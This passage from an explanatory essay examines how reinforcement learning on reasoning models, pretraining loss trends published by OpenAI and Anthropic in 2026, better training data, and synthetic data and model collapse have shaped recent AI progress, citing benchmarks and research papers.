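If the model writes eight answers and two are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433, leaving the format reward aside. Each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the two correct answers more likely and those in the six wrong ones less likely. Limits on how much the model can change keep training stable. DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers.

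If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. So it needs problems that it solves some of the time. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 15% chance of producing at least one correct answer in a group of 16. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance is under 2%.

This kind of training doesn't need new human text because the model writes the text it learns from. People or other programs supply the problems and a way to check the answers. At least in mathematics and programming, the checker provides the signal that critics had found missing from Aschenbrenner's comparison with AlphaGo. Problems can also be reused more times than text because the model produces new attempts on every pass. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), Tan, Geng and colleagues found that reusing mathematics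 problems about 25 times worked nearly as well as using new ones. But somebody still has to find problems of suitable difficulty, and no program can reliably tell whether an essay or a business plan is good.

### The results that changed minds

Much of the early evidence came from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 problems, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem and 83% when it gave the most common answer from 64 attempts. With 1,000 attempts and a learned scoring function to choose among them, o1 reached 93%.

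R1-Zero gives a cleaner before-and-after comparison because its starting point is known. On the same contest, its score rose from 15.6% before RL to 71.0% after, and to 86.7% with a vote over 64 attempts. Its answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, which is the first step up in Aschenbrenner's table, though DeepSeek had not rewarded length.

R1-Zero mixed languages and its reasoning was hard to read, so for R1, its main model, DeepSeek added some worked examples and further rounds of training. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME 2024 math exam, about level with o1, and DeepSeek let anyone download it. DeepSeek later reported that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 101,000 GPU-hours, less than 4% of what pretraining the base model had taken.

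OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, a week after Sutskever's talk and on the day the Wall Street Journal reported problems with OpenAI's next large model. o3 scored 96.7% on the AIME. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 87.7%, compared with 78% for o1. It resolved 71.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which come from real software projects. It also solved about 25% of the research-level problems in FrontierMath, where no earlier model had solved more than 2%.

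The o3 that customers eventually got did not match some of those results. OpenAI released a different version in April 2025, and Epoch AI measured it at about 10% on FrontierMath, which was still a large gain over earlier models. According to OpenAI, the released o3 could solve 98.4% of the 2025 AIME problems in one attempt when it was able to run code, and all of them when its answers were chosen by a vote over eight attempts, so the contest was no longer useful for comparing the best models.

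### Progress while pretraining changed little

A mathematics contest tests only a narrow range of abilities. To compare models from different years more broadly, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It scales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, compared such scores with pretraining losses that OpenAI had published the month before. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage, so it can help separate the contributions of pretraining and RL. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses of about 0.902 to 0.904 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. GPT-4.5,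 which had a lower loss, scored 137. OpenAI gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with hardly any change in loss, but only 10 between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which had a much larger pretraining run and no reasoning training.

Only part of the 22-point gain is due to RL. o3 spends far more compute on each answer than GPT-4o, and it had probably received other kinds of additional training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes "much of the gain" to RL, and the figures support little more than that. DeepSeek's models also suggest that RL helped. V3 and R1 were trained from the same base model, and Epoch AI scores V3 at 133.1 and R1 at 139.7. That gap probably understates the effect of RL, because DeepSeek had already used an early R1 model to improve V3's reasoning.

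Progress at the frontier as a whole also sped up. Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the acceleration at about 90% and dated it to April 2024, five months before o1. The exact date is uncertain because few models set new records in that period and their individual scores are uncertain by several points. Together, the two estimates suggest that the pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024.

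The change reached companies at different times. In November 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist, who had written "Chinchilla's wild implications", discussed this in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong. nostalgebraist pointed out that the 2024 break was in OpenAI's own trend, which then shifted the frontier trend. Anthropic's trend showed no such break until late 2025, when it too roughly doubled. Many people attributed Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help with research, but nostalgebraist suspected that it was the gain from large-scale RL, arriving a year later.

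Epoch AI's scores support the timing. Anthropic's best model improved by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and by about 22 a year from then until June 2026. The explanation is less certain, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, could already reason at length, and it scored 7.5 points higher than the Sonnet of four months earlier. If RL caused the faster improvement after September 2025, Anthropic must have greatly increased the amount of RL, but it has not published figures that would show this.

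### Whether RL adds abilities

Aschenbrenner had written that models already had most of the raw ability and needed only a few extra skills. In 2025 researchers began to test the stronger claim that RL makes a model reliable at what it can already do but teaches it nothing new.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues gave base models and their RL-trained versions many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and often overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Given enough attempts, the base models could solve almost everything the trained models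 could. RL seemed to have made the models favor approaches that usually worked and use rarer ones less often.

Another result made RL look even less like a way to teach models new skills. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded a mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family at random. Its score on a standard test rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out habits the model already had. But random rewards mostly failed to improve other model families, so the result is partly specific to Qwen.

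The replies criticised the many-attempts measure and the short training runs. If a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256. The measure therefore barely rises when the success rate improves from 1% to 70%, although that improvement would matter a great deal to users. The measure also counts lucky guesses, and 256 random guesses at an AIME problem would include the right answer about 23% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an answer only if the reasoning behind it was also correct. The RL-trained model then stayed ahead of the base model however many attempts both had. However, they used another language model to judge the reasoning, and it could make mistakes. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the hardest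 cases by hand and found valid reasoning from the base models.

Longer training also gave different results. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 varied problems. It learned to solve some logic puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest on tasks where the starting model had been weakest. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues ran a more controlled test with invented functions that rearrange strings of letters. After RL on problems that combined two functions, their model could also handle longer combinations that were absent from its training.

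These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. RL can only reward answers the model produces, so it has to start with problems the model occasionally solves. Once the model solves those reliably, it can combine the skills involved and occasionally solve some problems that were previously out of reach. A short training run would mostly show the gain in reliability. The experiments used fairly small models and far less RL than the leading companies use, so they provide little evidence about how far this process can go.

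Reasoning models may not have sped up progress on every kind of task. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress. METR's time horizon (the length of task a model can complete half the time), the ECI and an index of mathematics benchmarks all sped up with reasoning models. There was no detectable speedup on WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working machine-learning code and no outside tools. The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, which is consistent with RL helping mainly where it can be applied directly. But WeirdML had only about a year of earlier scores, so Epoch AI could easily have missed a change there.

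### How far RL scales

Even if RL does teach new abilities, it may become too expensive. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued this in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), using two charts from OpenAI's o1 announcement that show accuracy on the AIME rising with RL compute and with test-time compute. He read the charts as showing that a hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, and that the line for RL was about half as steep, so the same improvement would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. He also estimated that matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute would take about a million times as much RL compute, based on a conversion between test-time compute and pretraining similar in spirit to the one Aschenbrenner took from Hex.

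This had not mattered at first because companies started with almost no RL. Ord estimated that they had already increased it about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Once RL makes up half of that cost, another tenfold increase makes the whole training run more than five times as expensive. Ord expected further gains to come mostly from longer reasoning, which customers must pay for on every question.

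The point about cost is hard to dispute. The slope estimate is less certain, because it comes from one contest with a maximum score of 100% and from charts without units of compute. When OpenAI released o3, it wrote that large-scale RL showed the same "more compute = better performance" trend as pretraining. The company had increased both RL compute and reasoning at test time by another order of magnitude and still saw clear gains. That is compatible with Ord's argument, which was about the size of the gain from each tenfold increase.

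Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) measured this more directly in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, with experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the success rate R after RL compute C with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, B sets how steeply the curve rises, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain. If B is 1, the model makes 90% of that gain by 9 times C_mid, but needs 99 times C_mid for 99%. The team predicted the rest of a run from its early part, and the prediction held up in a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours. Many changes to the recipe only changed how fast the model learned, but some raised the ceiling.

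RL runs into sharply diminishing returns when the base model and set of problems are fixed. Companies can change both, and through 2025 their returns held up better than Ord's argument might suggest. From o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5.2 a year later, OpenAI gained 10.6 points on Epoch AI's index. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company's pretraining loss had changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits SemiAnalysis' report that OpenAI's gains came from training after pretraining. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much more RL compute the 10.6-point gain took, so it doesn't establish how much performance improves with additional RL compute. Scores from 2026 don't establish this either, because OpenAI's pretraining was improving again by then.

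### Whether RL replaces pretraining

RL made larger pretraining runs less urgent, but most of the evidence suggests that RL depends on a good base model. DeepSeek first tried its method on two small models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and saw no meaningful improvement on the AIME. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 47%, compared with R1-Zero's 71%, though those two models differed in more than size. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model had a higher performance ceiling, and that it beat a smaller model's best result using a sixth of the RL compute.

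Zhang, Neubig and Yue tried to isolate the role of pretraining in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), using small models and artificial problems whose content they fully controlled. RL added real ability when the problems were slightly too hard for the model. The model could carry a skill over to another setting only if that setting had appeared at least occasionally in pretraining.

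Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the other methods in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data. o3 shows how much a company can gain from better harnessing alone. Still, no leading language model appears to have reached its abilities through RL without extensive pretraining first.

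In 2025, the choice between scaling pretraining and scaling post-training depended largely on cost and time. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI could make progress faster by scaling up post-training on a smaller model than by building on a much larger one. Post-training was then a small part of total training compute, so OpenAI could expand it quickly without a much larger budget. Epoch AI expected this to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

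## What the pretraining measurements published in 2026 show

Google publicly disputed the idea of a pretraining slowdown when it released Gemini 3 in November 2025. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads the Gemini project, credited the model's improvement to better pretraining and post-training. He said the jump from Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the team had seen, with "no walls in sight". But Google published no measurements, and Vinyals was promoting a new product.

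On 22 November 2026, Pachocki of OpenAI released the pretraining losses of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to an internal model not yet available to customers. He wanted developers to adopt common limits, so that no company would train past a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pretraining matters for monitoring because a model's ability to reason without writing down its steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, as Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that month.

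### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI measured all 13 models on the same sample of code from its own codebase. It keeps this code out of its training data, whereas a model may have seen the questions in a public benchmark. Weights & Biases, which sells tools for training models, reports that OpenAI had already judged GPT-4.5 on internal code.

The table also converts each loss L into a typical probability, e^(−L), which is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

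| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o, o1 and o3 (2024–2025) | 0.902 to 0.904 | just over 40% |
| GPT-6 and later (2026) | below 0.8 | 45% or more |
| Best level Pachocki discussed (2026) | about 0.76 | 47% |

These losses are not comparable with Chinchilla's on web text; they are much lower because code is more predictable than prose. A few percentage points of probability per token matter more than they seem to, since a model has to get many tokens right in a row. *OpenAI又想叫暂停* (苏, 2026) reports that Pachocki wrote that at a loss of about 0.76, the models began solving one challenging mathematics problem after another without training aimed at those problems. He expects abilities that nobody can yet foresee at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, where the typical probability per token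 would reach about 50%.

The curve is nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The exception is GPT-4.5, a larger model. Mowshowitz points out that its loss is similar to that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. Steady improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) puts the break between them in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. At the later rate, OpenAI makes a year's worth of the earlier progress in about seven weeks. The fit excludes the internal model.

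The factor of seven depends on how one draws the lines. Much of the early decline in loss is the 0.08 drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o3 in April 2025, the loss fell by less than 0.01. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR later gave a range of roughly four to ten times, depending on the fit.

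Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took OpenAI's figures as confirmation of what he had been saying for a year, that pretraining was still improving but had become too boring to attract attention. He also wished for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. That version would be more useful for settling the 2024 dispute. A plot against dates shows when OpenAI's base models improved, but outsiders can't tell from it whether returns to compute were steady or shrinking unless they know how much compute each model used.

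### Doubts about the measurement

OpenAI acknowledges that its sample is small. The sample also contains only code, so a company can lower its model's loss on it by training on more code, without making the model better at predicting other text. Toby Ord, who had questioned how far RL scales, suspected that the shape of the curve was a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubted this but did not rule it out.

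GPT-4o's new tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may have distorted one part of the curve. It is unclear whether the published figures correct for the change. Longer tokens contain more information and are harder to predict, so loss per token rises with token length even if the model predicts the text equally well. If the new tokens were 5% longer on this code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.903 would correspond to 0.86 per old token, and its improvement over GPT-4 would be about 0.05 instead of less than 0.01.

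The change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could make the improvement between them look too small. It can't explain why the loss stayed flat from GPT-4o to o3 and GPT-5.2, which all use the same tokenizer, so the flat loss across these later models is the more reliable evidence.

The sudden improvement in 2026 also does not show up in two broader measures of ability, the ECI and METR's own capability index. In a research note of 5 December, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested that models differ both in how well they predict a single token and in how well they use many output tokens. Benchmark scores depend on both abilities, while pretraining loss measures only the first. An index could therefore rise steadily if OpenAI's gains came mostly from better use of long reasoning until 2025 and more from better base models in 2026.

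This is plausible and agrees with Epoch AI's observation that the 2024 acceleration coincided with more RL, longer reasoning and more computation per answer. But METR presents it as a hypothesis, in a format that it reviews less than its full reports. Benchmarks that have become too easy may also hide some of the improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, so a better model could score only slightly higher on those tests.

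### Why OpenAI's base models barely improved

GPT-4.5 shows that, with the text it had by early 2025, OpenAI could already train a considerably better base model than the ones its later products used until 2026. A shortage of text, the explanation that best fits the data wall, therefore cannot have been the main thing holding those products back. OpenAI's staff still took the problem seriously. In April 2025 Daniel Selsam, who had worked on GPT-4.5, said in a company video that compute was growing much faster than data, so data would become the bottleneck of standard pretraining.

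Progress at other companies is weaker evidence against a general data shortage, because developers differ in how well they extract, filter and rewrite roughly the same public web. Aschenbrenner had predicted that one lab might get stuck while another broke through. OpenAI could have had a data problem that Google had already solved, and outsiders would still have seen progress at Google.

Failed or postponed training runs fit the timing better. gw (2026), in the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, treats this as the default explanation. SemiAnalysis had already reported that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining after GPT-4o. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That date is very close to METR's break. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from the base model behind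 GPT-6.2, enough time for a large run of three to four months. OpenAI could have fixed its problems, applied two years of improvements together, and then quickly trained several larger models on computing power it previously couldn't use well.

Pachocki's account is similar. 苏 reports that he attributed the faster decline mainly to long-running research and investment in compute, and only a small part so far to AI automating research. The cause matters because an acceleration that comes from a backlog should fade once the backlog is gone, while one that comes from AI doing the research might continue.

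OpenAI also had a commercial reason to prefer smaller models. Pretraining can improve while the loss stays flat if the company is making the model cheaper to run at the same time. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a 400-billion-parameter model trained on 8 trillion tokens has the same loss as a 100-billion-parameter model trained on about 26 trillion. The smaller model needs slightly less training compute and costs roughly a quarter as much to run. It also makes RL cheaper, because the model writes millions of long answers during training. OpenAI has not published the sizes of these models, but the large difference in price between GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o suggests that it made this kind of trade.

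The last possible explanation for the slowdown is that RL took compute away from pretraining. OpenAI prioritized reasoning models when its compute was limited, but RL still used little compute compared with pretraining. RL is more likely to have made a bigger pretraining run less urgent than to have used up the chips for it. RL and pretraining may have competed more for compute in experiments, but the companies have not disclosed how much compute their experiments used.

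The best-supported account is that OpenAI's attempts to scale went badly, and that RL on a smaller, cheaper base model let the company wait.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic also depended on public text, so its figures provide a comparison. On 4 December 2026 Kaplan published the company's pretraining loss over time in response to Pachocki. METR, in an update that Techkoll describes, found that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear. The companies used different data sets, so the shapes of their loss curves are comparable but the levels are not.

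Anthropic's steadier curve makes a worldwide halt in pretraining progress very unlikely. It also suggests that part of OpenAI's sharp acceleration was catching up after a bad period. Kaplan warned that loss is not a full measure of progress, because it misses the gains from RL. He saw this as a problem for Pachocki's proposal, because a limit on loss would give companies a reason to push RL harder.

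Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning methods that achieve more with the same compute, had driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

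The growth rate behind the data-wall forecasts implies about 5.4×10²⁶ FLOP for the largest runs in 2026. Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than a fifth of that, which helps explain why training text did not run out. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs only about 18 trillion tokens, well under the 30 trillion Aschenbrenner counted in deduplicated Common Crawl.

However, companies overtrain their models, which can cancel the saving. With a hundred times as many tokens per parameter, the same compute would require about 180 trillion tokens. The compute figure shows that frontier progress needed less compute than forecasters expected, but the amount of text remains uncertain because Anthropic has not published its ratio of tokens to parameters.

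### Better text instead of more text

Kaplan's "algorithmic progress" can include better training data, and a September 2026 experiment tried to separate the effect of better data from that of better training recipes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, collected publicly known training recipes and a public data set from each year between 2019 and 2025. The recipes ranged from the one for GPT-2 to the one for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They trained models on different combinations, such as an old recipe with new data, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run.

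The 2019 data set, OpenWebText, contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, public data sets such as UltraFineWeb drew on scrapes of the whole web and used classifiers trained to pick out the text most likely to improve a model.

Patel and Han could not fairly compare pretraining losses across models trained on different kinds of text, so they used average scores on ten relatively easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0 over the six years, and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7. If the gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or nearly a doubling of efficiency every year. The two kinds of improvement were largely independent, as a statistical model that added their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores.

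GPT-4 used about two million times as much compute as these runs. Removing poor text helps small models a lot because they have little capacity, while large models can absorb more text of mixed quality. The choice of test may also exaggerate the benefit of better data, because some newer filters select text that raises scores on similar benchmarks.

Patel and Han add that the main benefit of better model design may be that it makes very large runs possible. Many innovations prevent training from becoming unstable, running out of memory or slowing drastically when developers use more chips. An experiment that stops at 10¹⁹ FLOP measures little of this benefit.

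The experiment also provides little evidence about data scarcity. Its largest runs would need only about 6 billion tokens under the 20-to-1 rule, which even the 2019 data set could supply. It therefore measures the value of better text when that text is plentiful. A frontier developer that filters too strictly must repeat the remaining text dozens of times, which Patel and Han say works worse than keeping a larger, less refined data set. They did not test synthetic data. They note that the main source of pretraining progress would stall if synthetic data turned out to help little, though they had no particular reason to expect this.

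### Getting more from a fixed supply

In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues at Stanford studied how to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. Their main experiments used 200 million tokens. Repeating the text and enlarging the model eventually raised the loss, as the models memorised their training data.

The remedy was much stronger weight decay, a standard technique that discourages memorisation by pulling a model's parameters towards zero. The best setting was about 30 times the usual one, and with it the loss kept falling as the models grew. The team lowered the loss further with ensembles, training several models independently on the same text and averaging their predictions. Extrapolating to unlimited compute, they estimated that the combined method could match their baseline with 5.17 times less data.

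Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but the team trained a single model, an eighth of the ensemble's size, to imitate it and kept 83% of the benefit. The researchers' scaling laws predict that the saving in data persists with more text, but this is a long extrapolation, because commercial models train on tens of thousands of times more than the 200 million tokens used in these experiments. The result shows that the limits on repetition measured by Muennighoff and colleagues depend partly on the training recipe.

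Rewriting is another way to reuse text. For its 2025 report on Kimi K2, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained a model on the same material in three ways and then asked it short factual questions. The model answered 23.8% correctly after ten passes over the original text, 27.4% after ten passes over a single rewritten version, and 28.9% after one pass over each of ten different rewritings. The rewritings added no new facts, so the model must have learned more from seeing the same facts in different words. This supports Aschenbrenner's guess that models could learn far more from the same text, though the gain was modest.

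Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models to test synthetic text more broadly in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). With larger data budgets, models trained on a mix of about one-third rewritten web text and two-thirds natural text could reach the same loss five to ten times faster than with natural text alone. Rewritten text alone was no better than natural text. Training only on newly generated, textbook-style material gave clearly worse results on many kinds of text, especially with small amounts of data.

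### Model collapse

The strongest objection to synthetic data in 2024 was "model collapse", the loss of quality when models train on the output of earlier models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Errors accumulated and rare features of the original text disappeared, until later models produced nonsense. The decline was much smaller when they kept 10% of the original data in each round.

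Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that replacing the old data was the main problem. They added each generation's output to the existing data instead, as happens on the web. In a simple linear model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations n if each replaces the last. If the data accumulate, the error grows with

1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/n²

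This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the error stays bounded. Each new batch of errors has less influence because it makes up a smaller share of the total. The team found the same contrast in experiments with small language models.

Accumulation does not remove every risk. Dohmatob and colleagues showed in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that, in a simplified mathematical setting, even 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its data set grows. In practice, Kang and colleagues saw no sign of collapse with mixtures containing rewritten text, but they saw some of the predicted pattern with textbook-style synthetic text.

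By late 2026, model collapse looked like a real problem caused by careless training rather than a general barrier. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping human text in the mixture, giving the model a source to rewrite and discarding poor output. They can also check synthetic code and mathematics automatically. Patel and Han say the leading companies use synthetic data widely, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's pretraining losses both fell in 2026. The companies have not disclosed how much of their training text is synthetic, so the loss curves cannot show how much it contributed.
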